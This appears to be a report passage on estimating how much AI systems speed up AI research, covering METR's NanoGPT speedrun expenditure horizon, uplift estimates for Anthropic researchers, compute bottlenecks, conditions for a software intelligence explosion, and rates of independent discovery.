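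Public competitions provide evidence over a longer period. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the least time on fixed hardware. METR examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four contained a deep new idea, though one agent found a setting that had had no effect for months without anyone noticing. Many recent human records are similar, so METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. The list of records also leaves out every failed attempt and the cost of running the agents.

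### The expenditure horizon

To compare agents with people more fairly, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make equal progress on the same problem. Below this budget the agent makes more progress, and above it the person does. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun.

The calculation starts with what it costs people to improve the speed by 1 per cent. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together improved the speed by 9.8 per cent, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. A language model estimated 10 hours for each 1 per cent from the code of the recent records. It had underestimated the effort behind the contributors' six records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent improvement costs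 about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR treats this cost as constant. It changed little while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which would put β near zero over that range. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

METR then had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for the models and their experiments. It re-ran the apparent improvements many times, because training times vary by chance. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 found a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 one of about 1 per cent.

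The final step is to find where the two lines cross. A person with $3,300 would be expected to achieve an improvement of 3,300/2,500, or 1.3 per cent. Opus 4.8 achieved the same improvement for the same money, so its expenditure horizon is $3,300. A person with $10,000 would be expected to achieve 4 per cent, far more than either agent did. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

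| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost could well be higher than $2,500, since METR's estimate leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and the earlier research they drew on. But the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

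A laboratory cannot double the gain from an agent by running it twice. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, which they soon exhaust, while people can go on to harder ones. Volunteers had already spent almost two years removing the easy inefficiencies from the speedrun's code, so Opus 4.8's 1.5 per cent speed-up there is compatible with Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark, even apart from the difference between the models.

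With a horizon of $3,300, the agent's early work replaces less than $3,300 of human effort, so it would save less than 7 per cent on a $50,000 project. But this estimate covers only what agents do alone, and a person working with an agent may do much better than either. Training on the speedrun could inflate an agent's result, while improvements that earlier agents had already made would reduce it. If agents some day keep up with people at every budget, the lines will never cross and the horizon will no longer be defined. METR notes that if this happened across all AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D.

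### From the evidence to a range

Together, these measures can narrow down U, though none gives it directly. Anthropic's public figures for the second quarter of 2026 are the most complete, so they make a good example.

1. **Correct the output count.** Divide the eightfold rise in code by 1.22, 1.83 or 2.57, to cover the range of estimates for how much longer AI-written code is. This leaves a rise of 6.6, 4.4 or 3.1 times.
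2. **Convert code into research labour.** Raise the result to the power c, and try several values, since nobody has published the share of time that Anthropic's researchers used to spend coding.

| Share of time spent coding before AI, c | Code up 6.6 times | Code up 4.4 times | Code up 3.1 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

3. **Adjust for other work and for useless code.** If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, and coding was half of their work, U rises by 14 per cent. Code that nobody needed pushes it back down.
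4. **Discount the self-reports.** Developers in METR's first trial thought their tasks took 20 per cent less time with AI, when they took 19 per cent more. They had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to 2.7, and the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey range to 1.3. People with more experience of AI may judge better, so the correction is only a rough one.
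5. **Check against finished output.** In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, a 2.8-fold rise in coding activity came with a 1.3-fold rise in releases. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, where code rose 8-fold, finished output would have risen about 1.7-fold.
6. **Use the average, weighted by contribution.** A laboratory's total depends on all its researchers, and a median can hide large differences. At OpenAI the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

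These steps suggest that Anthropic's U is roughly 1.5 to 3, and most likely slightly above 2. The highest values in the table require that the code is nearly as compact as before and that researchers used to spend most of their time writing it. U would be close to 1 only if nearly all of the additional code were worthless. The range is wide, but it excludes both the eightfold gain suggested by the code count and the slowdown METR measured in early 2025.

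This still compares the system with having no AI at all, so estimating what one system adds means dividing U by the gain its users would have had without it. Anthropic's code output was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, so later systems can account for at most a further 3.2-fold rise. With c at 0.5, that gives a 1.8-fold gain over the earlier models, before any correction for less useful code. The system adds even less if a competitor's would have been nearly as good.

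The effect on the whole laboratory is usually smaller than U because experiments also need computing power. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in its August 2026 risk report, according to SiliconANGLE, that the pace of its AI progress had not yet doubled, though it was less confident of this than before.

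## From more effort to faster progress

However productive AI makes a laboratory's researchers, experiments still need chips and training runs still take months. Discoveries also get harder as a field advances. In AI research, though, faster progress produces better AI systems, which may speed up the next round of research.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 80 of them go on tasks that AI can do ten times faster. Those tasks now take 8 days and the rest still take 20, so the project takes 28 days and runs 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its tasks instantly, the project would take 20 days, so it could never run more than 5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was writing about computers that can speed up only part of a program. If tasks that take a share f of the time run n times faster, the whole runs faster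 by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/n)

Using AI for more tasks can therefore speed up a project more than making it better at the tasks it already does. If AI sped up 90 per cent of the work tenfold, the project would run 5.3 times as fast, which is faster than if AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly.

Amdahl's law assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. A real laboratory can change the list, for instance by planning its experiments more carefully so that it needs fewer of them. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power for experiments. Economists usually describe it with the constant-elasticity function:

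R = [h · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−h) · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is research labour, both human and AI, E is experimental computing power, and h is the weight of labour. When σ is 1, the function becomes R = L^h · E^(1−h). If L and E both start at 1 and have equal weights, and computing power stays fixed, research effort rises as follows as L grows.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
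| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | 2.00 | 30 | 240 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, but if σ is 1 or higher, more labour can raise it without limit. People who disagree about σ therefore make very different predictions about an AI that could replace all researchers, but they should nearly agree about today's systems. If AI doubles the value of researchers' work, roughly the estimate for Anthropic in 2026, research effort rises by 33 to 46 per cent, depending on σ.

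The weight of labour matters more for a gain of this size. This weight equals labour's share of research spending if the laboratory divides its budget well. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, doubling labour raises effort by only 18 to 26 per cent. So a labour gain, U, of 2 corresponds to a productivity multiple, k, of about 1.2 to 1.5 for the whole laboratory.

### How many tasks AI can take over

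Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks instead of two inputs. (He is not the Charles Jones of the idea production function.) In his model, people can do every task and machines only some, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The parameter θ describes how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Since σ = 1/(1−θ), a θ of −1 means a σ of 0.5.

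With θ at −1, progress per dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a sum, to which each task contributes the square root of its cost. A task's share of this sum equals its share of spending. Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of research spending in rich countries. If all of these became infinitely productive, the sum would fall by a third and progress would be (3/2)², or 2.25, times as fast. It would be only 1.5 times as fast if the laboratory could not move the money it saved to the remaining tasks.

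| What becomes infinitely productive | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25 |
| The same, and AI takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| The same, and AI takes over 50% of human tasks | 9 |
| The same, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The first row is the most relevant to AI as a research tool, because AI cannot replace particle accelerators, electricity or laboratory buildings. The last three rows assume that everything except human labour has become infinitely productive, so they are too generous for any field that needs such equipment.

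A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. The machines must also become about 100 times as productive as today's if they take over 60 per cent of those tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they take over 80 per cent. Jones applies this to the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, even millions of geniuses would not produce a tenfold speed-up.

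The evidence for a θ of −1 comes mainly from a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields from the make-up of research teams and found a median of about −1. Their estimates are based on differences between people, so applying them to machines requires a further assumption. History offers some support, since computers do in a minute regression calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. But calculation was only ever a small part of the work, so this history is much weaker evidence about AI that could do most of a field's tasks. Fields will also differ, because pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, whereas drug development depends on experiments in cells, animals and people.

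### Can better thinking replace experiments?

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and drug development. Its experiments run on computers, but the largest ones use a great many chips for months. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for the field from the way that four laboratories divided their spending between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024. A laboratory that minimises its costs will choose computing power and staff so that:

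ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing)

σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations to estimate a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and chips easy to substitute for each other.

They then tried a second version that replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its leading models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rose.

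The two versions conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending went up. Buyers behave this way when one input can readily replace another. But the leading models grew even faster than computing got cheaper, so a single experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Measured in experiments, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, which suggests that other inputs could not readily replace it.

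Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that labour alone cannot raise research effort beyond a ceiling. The second version has a worse problem with its data, because Whitfill and Wu applied the same 1:3 ratio of research to training computing throughout. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, even though they wanted to measure its effects.

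We still don't know how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of the scale, they can run a thousand times as many. But if their ability to predict from small experiments stayed fixed, those experiments would still have to grow along with the models, and the bottleneck would remain. Removing it would take AI systems that kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

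Researchers at AI companies also expect computing power to limit the gains, though they disagree about how much. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading companies to imagine replacing each of their colleagues with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much mental work. In this scenario, the companies' other computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Four of the five gave numbers for ten years of progress or less, and one for a longer period.

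| Researcher | Progress without the copies | Time needed with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years |

These answers imply progress 2 to 20 times as fast as before. With equal weights and λ at 1, the constant-elasticity function gives the same range if σ is between about 0.5 and 0.93. A lower λ would also explain the answers, because 900 times as many workers would get in each other's way.

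The researchers differed most about whether better decisions could make up for a shortage of chips. One thought moving staff and chips to the best projects would speed up a project by 5 per cent, while another guessed 10 to 100 times. One of them pointed out that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews date from March 2024, before researchers had any experience of handing over their work to coding agents.

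### How far ahead does a one-off gain put a field?

A system that gets past these bottlenecks raises the field's effective effort, but harder problems then absorb part of the gain. One can express what remains as time. Suppose that research effort grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that R = R₀ · e^(gt), and that a new system permanently multiplies it by x. Effort is then:

x · R₀ · e^(gt) = R₀ · e^(g(t + ln(x)/g))

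At every date, the field has the effort that it would otherwise have had ln(x)/g years later. It does not yet have the knowledge that it would have had by then. But if β is above zero, a field with less knowledge faces easier problems and catches up, so its knowledge eventually runs ahead of the old path by the same interval:

T = ln(x)/g

Neither λ nor β appears in this formula, so it avoids two of the least certain numbers in the whole estimate.

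| Permanent rise in effort | Effort triples yearly (AI) | Effort grows 7% a year (chips) | Effort grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Twofold | 7.6 months | 10 years | 17 years |
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 33 years | 58 years |

Extra effort moves a slow-growing field ahead by more years, but each of those years represents less progress. In the US economy, where the return to research, r, is about a third, permanently doubling effort would eventually increase knowledge by about 26 per cent. The same doubling in AI research, with r at 1, would double algorithmic efficiency.

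The gain takes time to arrive, and λ affects how long. In AI research, with λ and β both at 1, doubling effort puts the field 5.6 months ahead after one year and 6.9 months ahead after two. The pace multiple, m, falls from 2 on the first day to 1.2 after one year and 1.06 after two, so anyone who measured the pace two years after the release would barely notice the effect, despite the 6.9-month lead.

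The formula assumes that everyone else's effort would have kept growing. In a field whose budgets have stopped growing, g is zero and the lead keeps widening. If λ is 1, doubling the effort in such a field halves the time to every later milestone. The same system therefore saves more time in a stagnant field than in one whose funding is growing quickly.

A system that keeps improving raises g itself, so the pace of progress rises by r times the increase in g and stays higher for as long as the improvement continues. In most fields that improvement has to come from outside the field, but AI research may produce it through its own progress.

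### When progress speeds itself up

The idea production function shows when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. The pace of progress is R^λ · A^(−β). If algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent, harder problems slow the pace by β per cent. But better algorithms also make better AI systems, and if those systems raise research effort, R, by z per cent, the pace rises by λz per cent. Progress speeds up if λz is greater than β, or equivalently if r · z is greater than 1.

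Cunningham and colleagues split z into two parts that one can try to measure separately. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, ECI, as the measure of capability. Let q be the number of ECI points that a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (2.72), and let p be the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with people and computing power held constant, is:

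r · p · q > 1

They set r at 1 and estimate q at about 6.5 from how models' ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling computing power. The condition is then met if p exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

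To estimate the actual value of p, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. They assume there was no clear uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop's strength, r · p · q, is then 0.56, just over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. At 15 per cent per point, the same 16 points would have made research about 12 times as productive.

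The calculation is rough, as its authors acknowledge, and most of the obvious corrections lower the result. The survey and the 16 points refer to different models. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and if the true gain were twofold, the result would be only 4 per cent per point. The reported gain also applies to researchers' own work, which is only part of research effort. However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the first eight points together had raised productivity by only 20 per cent, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 15 per cent to reach a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that p has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

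They also suggest a way to estimate p without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. If laboratories divide their budgets well, the effect of more copies on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes on running them. For p to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be at least half with the 30 per cent figure, and with the 15 per cent figure even 100 per cent would fall just short. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the share, but it is probably well below half, so this method also suggests that the loop is still too weak.

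The threshold depends heavily on r.

| Return to research, r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Equivalent uplift over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 12 times |
| 1.2 | 13% | 8 times |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.7 times |
| 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |

The last row uses the estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with effort tripling as before. If r is near 2 and Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain, AI progress already meets the condition. The conclusion that it does not therefore depends on a low r, on discounting the staff's report, or on both. A twofold gain over 16 points would not meet the condition in any row, and the evidence on self-reports makes a twofold gain more believable than a fourfold one.

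A loop can matter for m even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Each gain in efficiency adds some research effort, which produces a further, smaller gain. With constant elasticities, these gains add up like a geometric series, and the long-run return to research rises from r to r/(1 − rpq). At a loop strength of 0.56, the return rises from 1 to 2.3, so a permanent 5 per cent increase in outside effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 12 per cent. With a twofold uplift, the loop strength is 0.28, and the same increase would yield about 7 per cent. An estimate that ignores this feedback will therefore be too low.

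### If AI did all of the research

Most AI systems now assist researchers, so much of the debate is about what would happen once AI could replace them. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", an enormous acceleration driven by better software alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the historical record that they and others examined does not suggest that accumulated knowledge accelerates research by itself, so the acceleration would have to come from AI systems joining the research workforce.

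In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out the simplest version of the full-automation case. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, labour grows in proportion to A, so z is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. They argue that better training methods could have the same effect by making each AI researcher more capable, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

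Their main evidence on r comes from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The underlying averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The pace is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about a year and a half, at which point progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

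A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. Most economists expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take nearly two years instead. The direction of the result depends on r, but its speed depends on the individual values of λ and β.

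The estimates of r are also uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow after the initial jump from automation. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people who had published in each subfield, so the result depends on where one draws the subfield's boundaries. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower once it stopped. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

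A fixed supply of computing power for experiments could also stop the loop, even if r is well above 1. Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for this case in each range of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the same r > 1. If σ is 1, labour's weight multiplied by r must exceed 1, so with equal weights an r of 1.9 would not be enough. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling as AI researchers are added, and progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries got easier as knowledge accumulated. Nothing in the record of AI or other fields makes that likely.

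A laboratory could escape this limit by obtaining more chips. Better AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for chips and data, which produce better systems. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out the general condition for several such loops acting together. They found, according to Chan and colleagues, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But new chip factories and data centres take years to build, so this route is slower than one that needs only better software.

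Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence, but they agree that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the necessary threshold. Their conclusion is compatible with the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work. With r at 1 and the fourfold uplift, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency now adds about 0.56 per cent to research effort. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if it added 1 per cent and r were above 1. The outcome depends largely on how quickly automation closes that gap, and on whether computing power becomes the limit first.

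### Scale, data and narrow gains

Both calculations assume that better algorithms would keep arriving, and keep helping, even if computing power stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this. They found that algorithmic efficiency in initial training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year in the largest models but only about 1.5 in small ones. Some of the best-known advances help little without a great deal of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in smaller ones.

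In an extreme version of this problem, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power, and capability then stops rising until more chips arrive. In a milder version, if efficiency could grow only 1.5-fold a year without larger models while effort tripled, r would be about 0.37 and the threshold would rise from 15 to 42 per cent per ECI point.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that the bias towards large scale may come from how researchers chose their problems. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work on more chips, and they could not have tested methods for computers they did not have. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. The reply is reasonable, but no leading laboratory has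 had to work this way for long, so there is little evidence of how fast research could go under those conditions.

A shortage of data could also weaken the loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". A laboratory can probably benefit only once from better filtering of internet text. Chan and colleagues add that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. However, models now learn much of their mathematics and programming by trying problems and checking the results, and AI systems could help create such problems. This approach suits AI research, where a computer can test many proposed improvements quickly, but not biology, where the tests take place in the physical world.

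That difference could lead to an acceleration that stays narrow. An AI system needs only the abilities that improve algorithms to keep the loop going, and those abilities might advance rapidly while its usefulness in medicine or business grew at an ordinary rate. In that case, m would be large if one measured progress by algorithmic efficiency and much smaller if one measured it by what AI can do for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They note that it might not stay narrow, since a system very good at improving algorithms might find one that let models learn new subjects from very little data.

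Even a narrow acceleration could end quickly if AI improved only part of the training process. Suppose that training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. However much it improves that step, the total computing power required can't fall by more than half, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some steps also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might therefore cause a few months of rapid progress that meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but this would then stop until AI learned to improve the remaining steps.

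## What others would have found anyway

Users of a new AI system may reach a result first and still change little, because somebody else was about to reach it. Counting everything they produce therefore overstates the system's effect on the field. If rivals would have reached the same result eight months later, the system's effect is that people can use the result and build on it eight months sooner.

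### Counting months instead of results

Let v be the value of a result per year of use, L the number of years people use it, and D the delay until somebody else would have found it. Simply counting results would credit the system with v × L, but its real contribution is v × D if D is shorter than L.

Suppose a system's users find a cheaper way to make a catalyst, and the new method saves an industry $3 million a year for 20 years. Crediting the system with all of those savings gives $60 million. If rivals were eight months behind, the system's real contribution is eight months of savings, or $2 million. Now suppose three later improvements, each worth $1 million a year, could not begin until the new method existed. They also arrive eight months sooner, which adds another $2 million.

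No part of the later work can arrive more than eight months early, however long the chain. The head start is often shorter because later results also depend on other things. If one of the improvements also needs an instrument that will be ready five months after the users' discovery, finding the method early brings that improvement forward by only three months.

The same reasoning applies to the system itself. Suppose a laboratory's system makes the whole field 5 per cent faster, but the laboratory could have bought an equally good one from a competitor eight months later. The system then adds only eight months of faster work, which puts the field 12 days ahead. With β above zero, the field later loses some of that lead.

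Correcting an estimate of m for results that others would have found anyway can subtract duplicated work twice. A λ below 1 already accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work, so an estimate based on effort and a measured λ needs little further correction, but one based on a list of the system's discoveries needs the full correction. Both kinds of estimate have to account for rival systems.

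### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Finding D is the hard part. Sociologists have long argued that D is usually short, because several people have independently made the same discovery so many times. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries in 1922, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples: five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway.

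Robert Merton, another sociologist, had assembled 264 cases by 1961, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. In his view, a scientific genius is someone whose discoveries would have taken many lesser scientists to make, which would mean that geniuses speed up science but are not indispensable to it.

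Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that they happen, but not how often. People who compile these lists look for discoveries made independently by more than one person and do not count those made by only one. Famous discoveries are also more likely to be listed, because historians have researched their origins more thoroughly.

Many duplicate discoveries are only partly alike. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran a steamboat in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton opened his commercial service on the Hudson 24 years later, in 1807. Whether the two boats count as the same invention depends on how broadly we define the invention. A broad definition makes discoveries look more replaceable than they are, because the details that made one version useful may have had only one inventor.

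Merton pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. How close a discovery is to inevitable may depend on how many people are trying to make it. Suppose each team has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent with ten teams and 36 per cent with two. If a new AI system leads most of its users' rivals to drop a problem, the users' results become less likely to be found by anyone else, but only because fewer teams are still trying.

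A discovery also has to reach other researchers before it can speed up their work. Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other scientists had to rediscover them after his death. Merton argued that duplicate discoveries are not necessarily wasteful, because they make a field more likely to notice the result. The delay D should therefore be measured between the dates on which other researchers could use the result. If an AI company keeps a finding secret, its rivals can't use it until it leaks or they discover it themselves.

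### How often researchers are scooped

Surveys and databases give a better idea of how often researchers make the same discovery independently. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had published their results before them. Of those who replied, 63 per cent said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of it happening at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent.

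The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal inquiry to determine who was first when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02 per cent of patent applications over a similar period. The legal test is strict, so this rate leaves out inventions that were close enough to serve the same purpose.

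Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long the world would wait for a discovery if its discoverer gave up. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54 per cent. One can also calculate how many extra years of use the original discovery provides on average, for a result with a useful life of 20 years.

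| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average extra years of use, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 19.8 |
| 2% | 67% | 16.6 |
| 3% | 54% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 8.8 |
| 50% | close to 0 | 2.0 |

On these figures, most results are hard to replace, contrary to what Merton expected. But the calculation assumes the yearly chance stays constant, when it could rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in or fall as the field moves on. It also treats all results alike. Clancy thinks the most promising ideas attract many times as many researchers as a typical one, so there is a lot of redundancy in the central results of science and little in the rest.

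Counting papers can overstate a system's contribution when others would soon have found its most important results. Suppose that its users produce 90 ordinary results and 10 important ones, and that each important result is worth 20 times as much per year as an ordinary one. Suppose also that the yearly chance of rediscovery is 2.5 per cent for ordinary results and 50 per cent for important ones. On average, nobody else would have found a result yet for 73 per cent of its useful life. Weighted by value, the average falls to 32 per cent, so counting papers would make the system's work seem more than twice as irreplaceable as it is.

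Other researchers are least likely to make a discovery soon when nobody can see its importance beforehand. Few people are looking for such results, so if one researcher gives up, the field may wait decades. An AI system that chose the same promising problems as everyone else would mostly bring discoveries forward by months, but one that explored neglected questions could make a longer-lasting difference with the same number of results.

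### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has unusually good records of who was working on what. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the upload and release dates to find teams that had finished work on the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's result.

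Researchers found 1,611 races to determine the same structure between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. In one of them, a team in California and a team in Leiden uploaded almost identical structures to an archive a week apart in spring 2013. The archive released the Californian structure in June and the Dutch one in August, so without the Californian team, an almost identical structure would have become public two months later.

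Some of the other 95 per cent of projects may also have been replaceable. The count leaves out rivals who were a year behind, because it includes only cases in which both teams finished before the first structure became public. Hill and Stein also left out ties, in which the releases came less than two weeks apart. Their figure is therefore best read as the share of projects for which D was a matter of months.

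Raced structures were more important than the others, as one would expect if researchers can tell which problems matter. They received 26 citations on average over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and were nearly twice as likely to be among the most cited tenth of papers. Hill and Stein's related model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors, who rush them. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins. Teams in a crowded field thus gain some of their speed by doing lower-quality work, and being first by two months is worth less if the second team would have done better work.

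Teams that lose a race still get some value from their work. Those that learned of a rival's structure after collecting their data but before uploading their own structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped at the last moment. They used the extra time to add more structures and study what the protein does, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure to solve their own. The v × D calculation leaves out this benefit. When one laboratory's AI system reaches a result early, its rivals can work on something else, so the field gains both the earlier result and whatever they find instead.

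Researchers' guesses about how close their rivals were may be too inaccurate to estimate D. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the rate in the archive was about 3 per cent. If AI researchers overestimate this risk too, they will think their discoveries are more replaceable than they are. In structural biology, though, a protein has one correct structure and most teams use the same method to find it. Fields with more open-ended questions probably have fewer exact duplicates and many more partial ones.

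### When leading researchers leave or arrive

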